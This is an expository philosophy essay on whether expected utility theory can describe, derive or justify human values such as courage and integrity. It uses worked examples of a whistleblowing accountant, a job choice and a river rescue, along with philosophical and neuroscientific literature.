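# Whether decision theory can ground human values, and the objection from courage and integrity

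## Expected utility theory and what it would mean to ground values in it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, especially when the outcome is uncertain. In its standard form, expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Economists use the theory to explain and predict behaviour, and philosophers use it to explain what it means to act rationally. Whether it can also account for what people value is disputed. People seem to care about many things at once, and some traits they admire in one another, such as courage and integrity, do not look much like picking the best expected outcome.

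Suppose an accountant at a hospital supply company discovers that it has been billing a public health fund for equipment it never delivered. If she reports the fraud to the regulator, she will lose her job and probably her profession, since the industry is small and people talk. The regulator may do nothing. She reports it, even though nobody would ever find out that she knew if she kept quiet.

Her friends say that she was brave, that she is honest and that she has integrity. Philosophers count all three as virtues. A virtue is an excellence of character, meaning a settled disposition to act, feel and judge well in some part of life. Courage is the virtue of facing danger or loss well, for a worthwhile end, without cowardice or rashness. People with integrity hold to the commitments they stand for, even when abandoning them would benefit them. Honesty is a settled unwillingness to deceive,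 together with the regard for truth and for other people that motivates it. These definitions concern how and why a person acts as well as what she does.

A decision theorist can easily describe the accountant's choice. She cared more about stopping the fraud than about keeping her job, thought the chance of success was good enough, and so took the option with the higher expected utility. An objector may reply that this description is wrong, because she was not weighing anything up, or that it is empty, because the theorist would have explained her silence in the same way if she had kept quiet. Who is right depends largely on what "utility" means.

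### Preference, probability and utility

A preference is an attitude by which an agent ranks one option above another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains choices, rather than the choices themselves. People with false beliefs can choose something they do not prefer. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he believes that Juliet is dead. He chose death when he could have eloped with her, but he did not prefer death to eloping.

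Probability, in this setting, usually measures how confident the agent is that something is the case, from 0 to 1. Utility is a number assigned to an outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act $A$ is then

$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(S_i)\cdot U(O_i)$$

where the $S_i$ are the states the world might be in and $O_i$ is the outcome of doing $A$ in state $S_i$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a small example, in which someone planning a long walk must decide whether to take an umbrella:

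| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now comes to 4 and leaving it to 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The advice is therefore arbitrary unless the gaps between the numbers represent something real about the walker.

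At the beginning of the twentieth century some economists, Vilfredo Pareto among them, thought that the sizes of the gaps between utilities had no meaning. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, any three numbers in that order fit. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes how choices between gambles can give the gaps meaning, a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey found in 1926 and the mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered and published in 1944 with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The worst outcome is assigned 0 and the best 1, by a convention like the one that sets the freezing point of water at 0 and its boiling point at 100. The utility of any outcome in between is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the agent thinks exactly as good. If a person likes a holiday in Cardiff best and one in Amsterdam least,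 and is indifferent between going to Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 for that person.

The same can be done, at least on paper, for the accountant. Her best outcome is that she reports and the fraud stops, though she loses her job. Her worst is that she loses her job and the fraud goes on. Silence lies in between. Suppose she is indifferent between silence and a report with a one-in-five chance of success. Then silence has a utility of 0.2 for her. If she believes the chance of success is one in two, reporting has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should report. A colleague with the same ranking might be indifferent only if the chance were nine in ten. Silence then has a utility of 0.9 for the colleague, who should keep quiet if the chance is one in two. This doesn't show that silence is worth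 more to the colleague than to the accountant in any absolute sense, because each number only places silence between that person's own best and worst outcomes.

### The four axioms and the representation theorem

The method works only on someone whose preferences are coherent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what coherence requires, and their conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory.

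Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes the first of three options at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, she likes the first at least as much as the third. Schwarz has an exercise about Maurice, who seems to violate transitivity. Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, because the mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between the mountains and home, he would choose the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and distinguishing outcomes in this way raises its own problems.

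Continuity made the measurement possible. It requires that if one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle option. The consequences look odd when the worst of the three is very bad. Few people think they would accept any risk of death for ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Someone who refuses any chance of committing some particular wrong, no matter what the prize, is a harder case for continuity.

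Independence requires that your preference between two gambles not depend on what they have in common. If you prefer coffee to tea, you should also prefer a coin toss between coffee and milk to a coin toss between tea and milk, since the chance of milk is the same in both. Schwarz also lists a more technical fifth axiom, that a gamble with further gambles as prizes is as good as the single gamble that gives the same final prizes with the same chances.

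Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem. An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function on which she prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. So anyone who obeys the axioms ranks gambles as an expected utility maximiser would, but the theorem does not settle whether a rational agent must obey them.

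The theorem does not show that the agent calculates anything. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma distinguishes using the theory to guide deliberation from using it as a standard for judging acts. The accountant may meet the standard without having multiplied any numbers. Expected utility could even be the right standard but a bad guide, if most people are poor at working it out and do better with rules of thumb.

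The theorem also does not show that agents pursue utility. In Hausman's words, utility "is not something people seek or accumulate". If Jill takes a banana and leaves the apple, she does so because she prefers the banana. Saying that she prefers it because it has more utility reverses the explanation, since the higher number only represents her preference.

Being able to represent a person with a certain utility function does not show that the function matches something in her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers note that if we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility with orderly degrees of belief, we can also represent her as doing something else with disorderly ones. It takes a further argument to show that the expected utility representation is the true one.

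### The minimal reading and the self-interest reading

On the minimal reading, utility is whatever the agent's choices can be represented as maximising, selfish or not. The self-interest reading takes utility to measure the agent's own welfare. Both readings use the same formulas, but they can lead to opposite conclusions.

If we score the accountant's outcomes by her own welfare alone, the best one is that she keeps quiet and keeps her job. Losing her job and being vindicated comes next, and losing it for nothing comes last. Keeping quiet is then better for her whether or not the regulator acts, so reporting would not be rational however likely it was to succeed. On the minimal reading, which uses her actual ranking, reporting was the rational choice.

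The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about two people interrogated separately, shows the same reversal. In Schwarz's version, each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Whatever his partner does, a prisoner who cares only about his own sentence does better to confess, while one who wants the smallest total sentence for the two of them does better to stay silent. Schwarz requires the outcomes to include everything that matters to the agent, and he explicitly does not use "utility" to mean personal welfare.

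The self-interest reading nonetheless has a long history in economics. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen traces it to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth did not believe this of actual people, most of whom he considered "impure" egoists. Sen also explains how the two readings become confused. One defines a person's preferences as whatever she chooses, defines her utility as a number that tracks those preferences, and then treats that number as a measure of her interests. Anyone who chooses consistently then counts as pursuing her own interests, whether she is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Sen calls this definitional egoism. Its conclusion follows entirely from the definitions, although it sounds like a discovery about human nature.

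Rational choice theory, as social scientists call models of this kind, is often accused of making morality impossible, but the complaint is fair only on the self-interest reading of utility. The argument is that if everyone maximises their own utility, the accountant must have got more out of reporting than out of silence, and a person who does right for what she gets out of it is not acting morally. Kant held something close to the last step, and an agent who only ever pursues her own welfare does have no room for acting from duty. On the minimal reading, however, it does not follow that the accountant got more out of reporting, because the utility is hers only in the sense that it is her ranking, and she can rank stopping the fraud highest.

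Part of the complaint still holds, because expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes, has no means of describing the reasons behind an agent's preferences. An accountant who reports fraud because it is wrong and one who reports it for the regulator's reward both rank reporting above silence. Their preferences would differ if the options included reporting without a reward, since the second accountant would then keep quiet. That difference is evidence about their reasons, but the utility function still doesn't represent the reasons themselves. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a larger framework to fill this gap, in which preferences depend on the properties the agent sees in each option. The gap may not matter for most economic purposes, but it matters for the virtues, because whether an act was honest or brave depends partly on why the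 person did it.

### Describing, deriving and justifying

Grounding human values in decision theory could mean using the theory to describe them, to derive them, or to justify them. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another.

To describe a person's values in the model, we need a utility function that fits them and leaves out nothing important. How hard this is depends on what counts as important. It may be enough for the function to match her choices across a wide enough range of options. If it must also capture what she saw in those options, there is a problem from the start, because the model doesn't represent her reasons.

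Deriving values is more ambitious. It means starting from the model, perhaps with some facts about human life, and arguing that a rational agent would be courageous or honest. The model alone cannot establish this because, as Thoma observes, expected utility theory does not prescribe anyone's ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. Hausman describes a character who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to one of carrots. By the theory's standards, this preference is not irrational unless he also prefers being healthy to being ill. A derivation of honesty therefore needs a premise about what people already want, and the conclusion is likely to depend mostly on that premise.

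Justifying values by the model means using expected utility to show why the accountant ought to value what she does, or why she did well to act on it. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, compares the axioms to the rules of logic. Logic can show that a set of beliefs is consistent, but not whether the beliefs are reasonable given the evidence. Similarly, showing that a person's preferences satisfy every axiom doesn't settle whether her desires track what is good. The preferences of the executive who set up the fraud may satisfy the axioms as well as the accountant's do.

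One could try to close this gap by changing what utility measures. The philosopher John Broome takes it to measure how good outcomes are, whatever the agent prefers. There is then a good case that the act with the highest expected utility is the right one, at least if rightness depends on the goodness of outcomes. But someone has to judge what is good before assigning the utilities, so the values come from that judgment and not from the theory. On the more usual view, utility represents the agent's preferences, so offering the utilities as her reason for having those preferences risks being circular.

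Each argument about the virtues, for or against the model, has to be tested against all three ambitions. Showing that honest people do better in the long run would be a step towards deriving honesty from self-interest. But it might give the accountant the wrong reason for being honest, and it would not help describe her if she expected to do worse.

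## Whether people have a single final goal

A common complaint about the rational-agent model, which describes people as maximising expected utility, is that it gives them a single goal when they plainly have many. The accountant wanted to stop the fraud, but she also wanted a comfortable life and time with her family. The complaint usually fails to distinguish three claims: that people have one final goal (one thing they want for its own sake), that this goal is simple, and that it never changes. A parent who wants only for her children to flourish has one goal, but it is complicated because flourishing involves many things. She may have had different goals before the children were born.

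### What a utility function requires

Suppose the accountant has lost her job and has two new offers. She can teach mathematics at a local school, or she can run the accounts of a relief charity overseas. She cares about comfort, which depends on her salary, about being useful to other people, and about time with her family. She scores each job out of ten on each value, multiplies the scores by weights that reflect how much each value matters to her, and adds up the results:

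$$U = 0.2\times\text{comfort}+0.5\times\text{usefulness}+0.3\times\text{family time}$$

| | Comfort | Usefulness | Family time | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Charity | 6 | 9 | 2 | 6.3 |

She should take the teaching job. She has three final goals here and one utility function. The function only represents her preferences, so it isn't a fourth goal that the other three serve. It could have three hundred terms, or combine them in a way other than adding, so her goals need not be simple.

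Whether a person's goals must stay fixed is less clear. The axioms of expected utility theory constrain her preferences at a given time, so she could satisfy them today and again in ten years with a different utility function. But anyone who infers one function from a long series of her choices has to assume that her preferences stayed the same, or include the changes in the outcomes. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give the example of someone who wants a sorbet when thirsty and a bag of fries when hungry. One function can cover both choices if a sorbet when thirsty and a sorbet when hungry count as different outcomes.

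People with many goals can therefore still be described as expected utility maximisers. Having many goals matters more for deriving the virtues from the model, because the derivation needs a premise about what people want, and that premise would be much easier to supply if everybody wanted one simple thing.

### Dominant and inclusive ends

Aristotle thought that everyone has one final end, which he called eudaimonia in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Translators usually render it as happiness or flourishing. He wrote that we choose honour, pleasure and virtue for themselves but also for the sake of happiness, whereas nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else. Elizabeth Anscombe objected to one argument for such an end in *Intention* (1957). She argued that although every chain of reasons for acting has to stop somewhere, they need not all stop in the same place.

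It is also unclear what Aristotle's final end contains. W. F. R. Hardie, in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965), distinguished a dominant end, which is one good that takes precedence over all others, from an inclusive end, which is a combination of many goods. In the last book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle ranks intellectual contemplation above every other activity, which suggests a dominant end. J. L. Ackrill defended the inclusive reading in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1974). He pointed out that we can do one thing for the sake of another because the first is part of the second. Golfers putt for the sake of playing golf, but putting isn't a means to golf the way buying a club is.

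If Ackrill is right, people can want friendship, knowledge and pleasure for their own sake and still have a single final end, since all three are parts of happiness. This makes the claim that people have one goal much easier to believe, but much less useful for making decisions. Telling the accountant to aim for the best combination of goods in her life doesn't help her choose between the school and the charity.

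A single dominant end would make choosing easier, and John Rawls thought this was most of its appeal. In sections 83 and 84 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he discusses Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who held that the end of life was to serve God and so save one's soul. Loyola concluded that we should prefer health to sickness, wealth to poverty or a long life to a short one only when doing so serves that end. Rawls replied that an end as vague as serving God leaves most choices open, while a definite one, such as wealth or power, makes a fanatic of anyone who subordinates everything to it. "Human good is heterogeneous because the aims of the self are heterogeneous," he wrote. He conceded that living for one end need not violate the principles of rational choice. His objection that it would strike us as mad is a judgement about what is worth wanting.

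Pleasure seems the most promising dominant end, since people can find it in almost anything. But pleasures differ in kind, intensity and duration. Rawls argued that choosing between a short, intense pleasure and a long, mild one raises the same problem of balancing that the dominant end was supposed to solve.

### Many values or one source of value

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that at least four things are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure and pain according to merit. He asked readers to compare two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. The first seemed obviously better to him, so he concluded that pleasure couldn't be the only good.

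Ross also thought that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue, and this view is hard to represent with a utility function. If we extend it to gambles in the natural way, even the smallest chance of some virtue is worth more than any amount of pleasure. Then no gamble between virtue and nothing is exactly as good as a given pleasure, but the continuity axiom requires that one be. So a person can have several values and still satisfy the axioms, but not if one value has absolute priority over another.

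In *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), Michael Stocker argued from the experience of conflict that there is more than one kind of value. If only one thing matters, someone who gets more of it seems to have nothing to regret, just as nobody who picks a ten-pound note over a five regrets the five. But the accountant may teach, be confident that she chose well, and still regret not helping people overseas. Thomas Hurka replied in *Monism, Pluralism, and Rational Regret* (1996) that such regret does not require different kinds of value. A doctor who can treat only the sicker of two patients may well regret that the other stays in pain, although relief from pain is the same kind of good for both. Regret therefore shows that a separate good was lost, but Stocker's argument needs that good to be of a different kind.

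Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, describes people as "a thousand shards of desire" and gives an evolutionary explanation of why they want so many things. Natural selection favours genes only for the number of copies they leave. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he argues that humans don't treat food and sex simply as means to leaving more copies because no ancestral brain could have represented that goal, let alone worked out that eating sugary food in autumn would help produce offspring the following summer. Evolution instead produced brains that found certain things rewarding, such as sweet food, sex, allies and discovery, because these had tended to go with reproduction. When humans became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. They still wanted these things when getting them no longer helped them reproduce,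 which is why they use contraception and listen to Bach.

This is a good reason to doubt that reproduction is the hidden goal of everything people do, but it doesn't rule out some other single goal. Monists about value, who hold that only one thing is good in itself, can accept the evolutionary account, because evolution may have given the brain many triggers for a single kind of reward. Jeremy Bentham and other classical utilitarians took the one good to be pleasure. On their view, friendship, knowledge and music are good only for the pleasure people get from them.

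The usual way to test this reply is to imagine keeping the pleasure and losing everything else. *Value is Fragile*, a later essay by Yudkowsky partly about artificial minds, describes a mind that feels as though it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, when it has done none of them. Anyone who thinks this life lacks something values more than the feeling. A hedonist may answer that people distrust the example because false beliefs usually lead to pain sooner or later, but that seems a weak explanation when, by stipulation, the false beliefs in the example never do.

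Yudkowsky also claims in the same essay that losing just one value can make all the others worthless. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. If value worked like the accountant's weighted sum, dropping one value would remove only that value's term and leave the rest unchanged. His claim makes sense if some values work more like the factors in a product, where one zero makes the whole product zero. A utility function can take that form too. So if he is right, human goals are hard to write down, but a utility function might still represent them.

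Psychologists have some evidence on whether pleasure or happiness is a single thing. Walasek and Brown report that studies of people's self-described well-being typically find at least three distinguishable components, though with a common statistical core, and that income predicts how satisfied people are with their lives but not how happy they feel. They admit that people might still maximise a single quantity, because these components might play no part in people's choices. Even if pleasure is the only good, people may not aim at it. Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, observed that those who pursue pleasure too directly tend to get less of it.

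### Two careers and a pay rise

More seriously, some options may not be comparable in the way the rational-agent model requires. The accountant's weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 made her choice easy, but I could just as well have picked others.

 Suppose she has thought about both jobs for weeks and cannot settle on any weights. The small-improvement argument then goes as follows.

1. She does not prefer teaching to the charity, and she does not prefer the charity to teaching.
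2. The school raises its salary offer slightly. She prefers teaching with the pay rise to teaching without it.
3. She still does not prefer teaching, even with the pay rise, to the charity.
4. If she had been indifferent between the two jobs, the pay rise would have tipped the balance. It didn't, so she was not indifferent.
5. She therefore neither prefers one of the original jobs nor is indifferent between them, and her preferences violate completeness.

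The fourth step relies on transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a person choosing between a soldier's career and a priest's. It points out that a theorist can keep completeness by calling her attitude indifference, but then has to give up the transitivity of indifference.

Someone who wants to keep both can say that the accountant does have a preference, or is exactly indifferent, and just doesn't know which. This is plausible in her case because careers are hard to foresee. The philosopher Ruth Chang therefore uses an example that leaves much less room for ignorance. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) describes Chang's diner, who has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, cares only about which is tastier, and finds neither tastier than the other. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie with cream still isn't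 tastier than the sorbet. The diner doesn't seem to be missing any fact about the taste, although people may be less reliable judges of their own small preferences than Chang assumes.

If ignorance is not the explanation, the two options may be impossible to compare, or it may be vague which is better. Chang proposes instead that they are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless painter she calls Talentlessi. She then considers a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, that runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no small improvement could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Her argument resembles the old puzzle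 about removing grains from a heap one at a time, so those who think the comparison is vague can resist it.

Chang thinks a person whose options are on a par can still choose rationally. The accountant can give herself a new reason for one option by committing to it. The utility function can't represent such a reason.

### Representing her with several utility functions

A decision theorist can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. The economist Robert Aumann helped to develop this approach in 1962. Under it, the accountant prefers one job to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose her set has two functions, the original and another that gives usefulness a weight of 0.6 and family time a weight of 0.2. The pay rise increases teaching's comfort score from 4 to 5.

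| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Teaching with pay rise | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Charity | 6.3 | 7.0 |

Both functions rank teaching with the pay rise above teaching without it, but they disagree about whether teaching ranks above the charity, both before and after the rise. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A much bigger rise that took comfort to 8 would put teaching ahead on both functions, at 7.5 and 7.4. So a person with incomplete preferences can still respond to money, and the accountant could still have plenty of definite preferences.

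The drawback is that the theory gives her less guidance. One rule lets her take any job that ranks first on at least one function, which allows both teaching at the original salary and the charity's overseas post. A more permissive rule allows any job unless some other job beats it on every function. The rules give different results if the charity also offers her a post at its headquarters, with 6 for comfort, 8 for usefulness and 4 for family time. That post scores 6.4 on the first function and 6.8 on the second. It comes second to teaching on one function and to the overseas post on the other, so the first rule excludes it, but the second allows it because no job beats it on both.

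Observers also learn less from what she does. If she takes the teaching job, they can't conclude that she thinks it at least as good as the charity. Goodman makes the same point about the diner who picks the pie. Observers also can't always measure her utilities with gambles, because she may rank a whole range of gambles neither above nor below a given outcome. Whether other people could exploit her through a series of trades is a further question.

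### Whether the brain uses a common currency

Although a utility function need not match anything in a person's mind, many neuroscientists think the brain values each option on a single scale, which they call a common currency, and picks the option with the highest value. If so, people would have a way of trading off very different goals, even if they couldn't describe it.

Much of the evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, researchers have found that some neurons track the value of each offer, some track the value of the chosen offer, and others track which juice the monkey chose. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, cites brain-scan studies of people in which two other regions respond more strongly to more valuable things, whether food, money, attractive faces or moral outcomes.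 Activity in those regions also predicts the rates at which people exchange one good for another.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that these signals may not be values, because anything that affects choice, such as attention, will correlate with value. In an early study of the region, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse, although its value in a common currency should be the same both times. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which as far as they knew in 2021 nobody had tried. If the neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce much the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml.

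They also think that people can choose well without computing values. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first, and consider the neighbourhood only if the rents are close. People may also learn what to choose without learning what it is worth. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. This makes sense if they had learned to pick one option of each pair and avoid the other, but not if they were comparing values.

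Experiments that interfere directly with the brain give the other side some support. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) passed a weak current through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys looked at the second of two juice offers. The monkeys chose more erratically, although the rate at which they traded one juice for the other stayed the same. The current had no such effect during the first offer, when there was nothing yet to compare. So the region probably helps to compare offers, but comparing two juices is very different from comparing comfort with usefulness. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) found that neurons in the amygdala, a structure deeper in the brain, responded equally to gambles that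 the animal treated as equally good. They studied two macaques.

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, gave monkeys a choice between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting them. They recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. At any moment, only about a tenth encoded both features of the chosen drink, while 20 to 30 per cent encoded a single feature. The neurons seemed to compare sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, depending on where the monkey was looking. A model that adds probability to sweetness also fitted the monkeys' choices better than one that multiplies them, although expected utility theory requires multiplying. These results count against the common-currency view, on which this region combines an option's features into a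 single value, but another part of the brain might combine them later.

Walasek and Brown reject a universal currency on psychological grounds. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates, one with a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, the other with scores of 40 and 7. They think no common scale determines whether the first candidate's advantage in research outweighs the second's advantage in teaching. That seems too strong as a general claim, since a tiny advantage in research surely wouldn't outweigh a huge one in teaching. But they are right that choosing without such a scale leads to inconsistency. If three criteria each rank the candidates in a different order, a committee that prefers whichever of two candidates wins on more criteria can prefer Ann to Ben, Ben to Cara and Cara to Ann.

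Sripada defends the common currency by broadening the ways the brain might use it. The brain may use it while learning what to do and then act without it, or use it to decide which shortcut is worth taking. Sripada concedes that a person who follows a shortcut does not choose directly by value, and that the experimental evidence is still disputed.

The defence also gives up the claim that a single utility function over the options can represent a person's preferences, which matters for expected utility theory. Suppose people like two job candidates about equally, one for her personality and the other for her work ethic. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles the first takes support away from the first but hardly any from the second. Sripada explains this with a model in which attention moves between personality and work ethic while evidence about value builds up for each candidate.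 The two similar candidates split the moments when attention is on personality. A brain that worked this way would use a common currency, but its preferences would depend on who else had applied, so no single utility function over the candidates alone could represent them.

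## Why courage is hard to describe as maximising expected utility

A person could rank all her options, satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still be a coward. So even if one utility function can represent everything people care about, describing someone as an expected utility maximiser might leave out what makes her brave. Most arguments for this view go back to what Aristotle said about brave people.

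### Aristotle's account of courage

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, treats courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness. Brave people fear the right things, for the right reason, in the right way and at the right time, and they stand firm because it is noble to do so. Cowards fear too much, and fear things they shouldn't. Rash people are overconfident about real dangers. Aristotle thought most of them were pretenders who wish for danger beforehand but shrink from it when it comes, whereas brave people are quiet beforehand and keen when they have to act. He also thought that someone who feared nothing, not even earthquakes, would be a sort of madman.

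He was thinking mainly of soldiers. He says that brave people, in the strict sense, are fearless about a noble death, and that we use the word only by analogy for people who are calm about losing money, so he might have hesitated to call the accountant brave. We now use the word more broadly, but what he says about motive still applies. He thought a man who dies to escape poverty or an unhappy love affair is a coward, because he is running away from something painful.

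Aristotle also lists five kinds of people who stand their ground without being truly brave. Citizen-soldiers do it because their city punishes cowards and honours the brave. Professional soldiers know from experience which alarms are false, but they are the first to run when outnumbered. Angry men charge like wounded animals. Optimistic men have won so often that they expect to win again, and ignorant men don't know that they are in danger.

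A decision theorist can describe most of these people quite well. The sanguine and the ignorant misjudge their probability of dying, while the professionals judge theirs correctly, and it is usually low. The citizen-soldiers assign a high utility to honours and a low one to disgrace. The theorist can't describe the noble end so easily, since a citizen-soldier and a brave man may both rank fighting above fleeing.

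### A rescue from a river

Self-sacrifice is the most obvious problem for the rational-agent model. Suppose a man walking alone by a river sees a child drowning. If he goes in, he has a 0.2 chance of drowning and a 0.5 chance of saving the child. If he stays on the bank, he will live and the child will die. His life has a utility of 100 for him.

On the self-interest reading he should stay, because going in gives him 0.8 × 100 = 80 and staying gives him 100. Courage is then simply a mistake. On the minimal reading, the child's life can count too. If it adds $v$ to the utility of any outcome in which the child survives, and $p$ is the chance of saving the child, then

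$$EU(\text{go})=0.8\times 100+p\times v$$

| Value of the child's life to him | Chance of saving the child | Going in | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 95 | 100 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 110 | 100 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 83 | 100 |

At the original odds he should go if the child counts for more than 40. If he values the two lives equally, he should go whenever the chance of saving the child is greater than his own chance of drowning. Rand and Epstein (2014) make a similar point about real rescues in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*. They think these rescues improve the overall outcome as long as the odds are good enough.

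The risk in the example is on the high side, but not absurdly so. The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who take extraordinary risks to save someone's life. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, 12 of the 94 people who received a medal in 2016 died attempting the rescue.

If the man drowns, he has lost everything that his own welfare consisted of, and he knew that he might. Ranking the attempt above staying on the bank doesn't make the loss smaller. A critic might complain that he hasn't sacrificed anything, since he got the option he ranked highest. Park and Park accept something like this in *Reason vs. Will for Altruism*, where they say that giving up a lesser value for a greater one is not self-sacrifice, however painful it feels. But this is true only if we measure the sacrifice in utility rather than in welfare.

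The last row of the table is more favourable to the model. With a 0.05 chance of success, the same man, with the same values, should stay out. A decision theorist can therefore distinguish a brave attempt from a rash one, at least once the man's utilities are settled. If the child counted 500 for him, going in at those odds would have an expected utility of 105, and he should do it. If the child counted only 5, he should stay on the bank even if his risk of drowning were just 0.03, since going in would then have an expected utility of 99.5. Most people would call him a coward or worse. Under expected utility theory, his choice is not a mistake. But Aristotle's brave person responds to danger as the situation merits, which implies that some ways of valuing the child are wrong.

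One could also doubt whether expected utility is the right standard for such a decision. Little (2026), in *Making decisions in a risky world*, argues that the rule makes sense only for choices people face repeatedly, so that good and bad luck average out. That would exclude the man's choice, since he could not repeat it if he drowned. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to single gambles as well as repeated ones.

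Little thinks that a poor tenant farmer would be prudent to avoid any option that might leave him in debt bondage for life, even if its expected return is much higher. This follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule may be good advice for the farmer, although maximising expected utility would also lead him to avoid the risk if bondage had a low enough utility. It would be terrible advice at the river, where the worst result of going in is that both of them drown, so anyone who followed it would stay on the bank however good the odds were.

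### Courage and the taste for risk

Expected utility theory can represent people's attitudes to risk. If someone prefers £50 for certain to a coin toss for £100, the second £50 adds less to her utility than the first, and economists call her risk-averse. One might therefore describe brave people as having little aversion to risk, or even a taste for it.

Suppose, however, that the man at the river enjoys danger so much that being in the water adds 25 to his utility whatever happens. Even with no child to save, going in is worth 80 + 25 = 105, so he should jump in. He would jump in when a child was drowning, as a brave man would, but also when no one was. Courage, unlike a taste for risk, requires a worthwhile end. Willingness to face danger also varies with the kind of danger. Aristotle knew of men who were cowards in battle but didn't mind losing money.

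Some evidence supports the distinction. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) reports personality tests of 347 people from six groups who had made a rare sacrifice to help others, including 27 Carnegie medallists and 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger. Compared with 207 controls, these altruists did not stand out for boldness or insensitivity to risk. Five of the six groups, including the medallists, scored higher on honesty-humility, which measures how unwilling people are to gain at others' expense. The researchers also tested a small sample of BASE jumpers, who parachute from cliffs and buildings. The jumpers were less emotional and more agreeable than other people of their age and sex, but did not stand out for honesty-humility.

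The same researchers measured how much less people care about others as they become more distant. Participants imagined a list of the hundred people closest to them and chose between keeping sums of money and giving them to someone at a particular place on the list. The usual pattern is

$$v=\frac{V_0}{1+kN}$$

where $v$ is the amount a person will give up, $V_0$ is roughly the amount for the person closest to them, $N$ is the recipient's place on the list and $k$ is how quickly concern falls off. If $V_0$ is 90, a person with a $k$ of 0.05 will give up 15 for the hundredth person on the list, and one with a $k$ of 0.01 will give up 45. If people valued lives in the same way, which nobody has shown, the second would go into the river after the child and the first would not.

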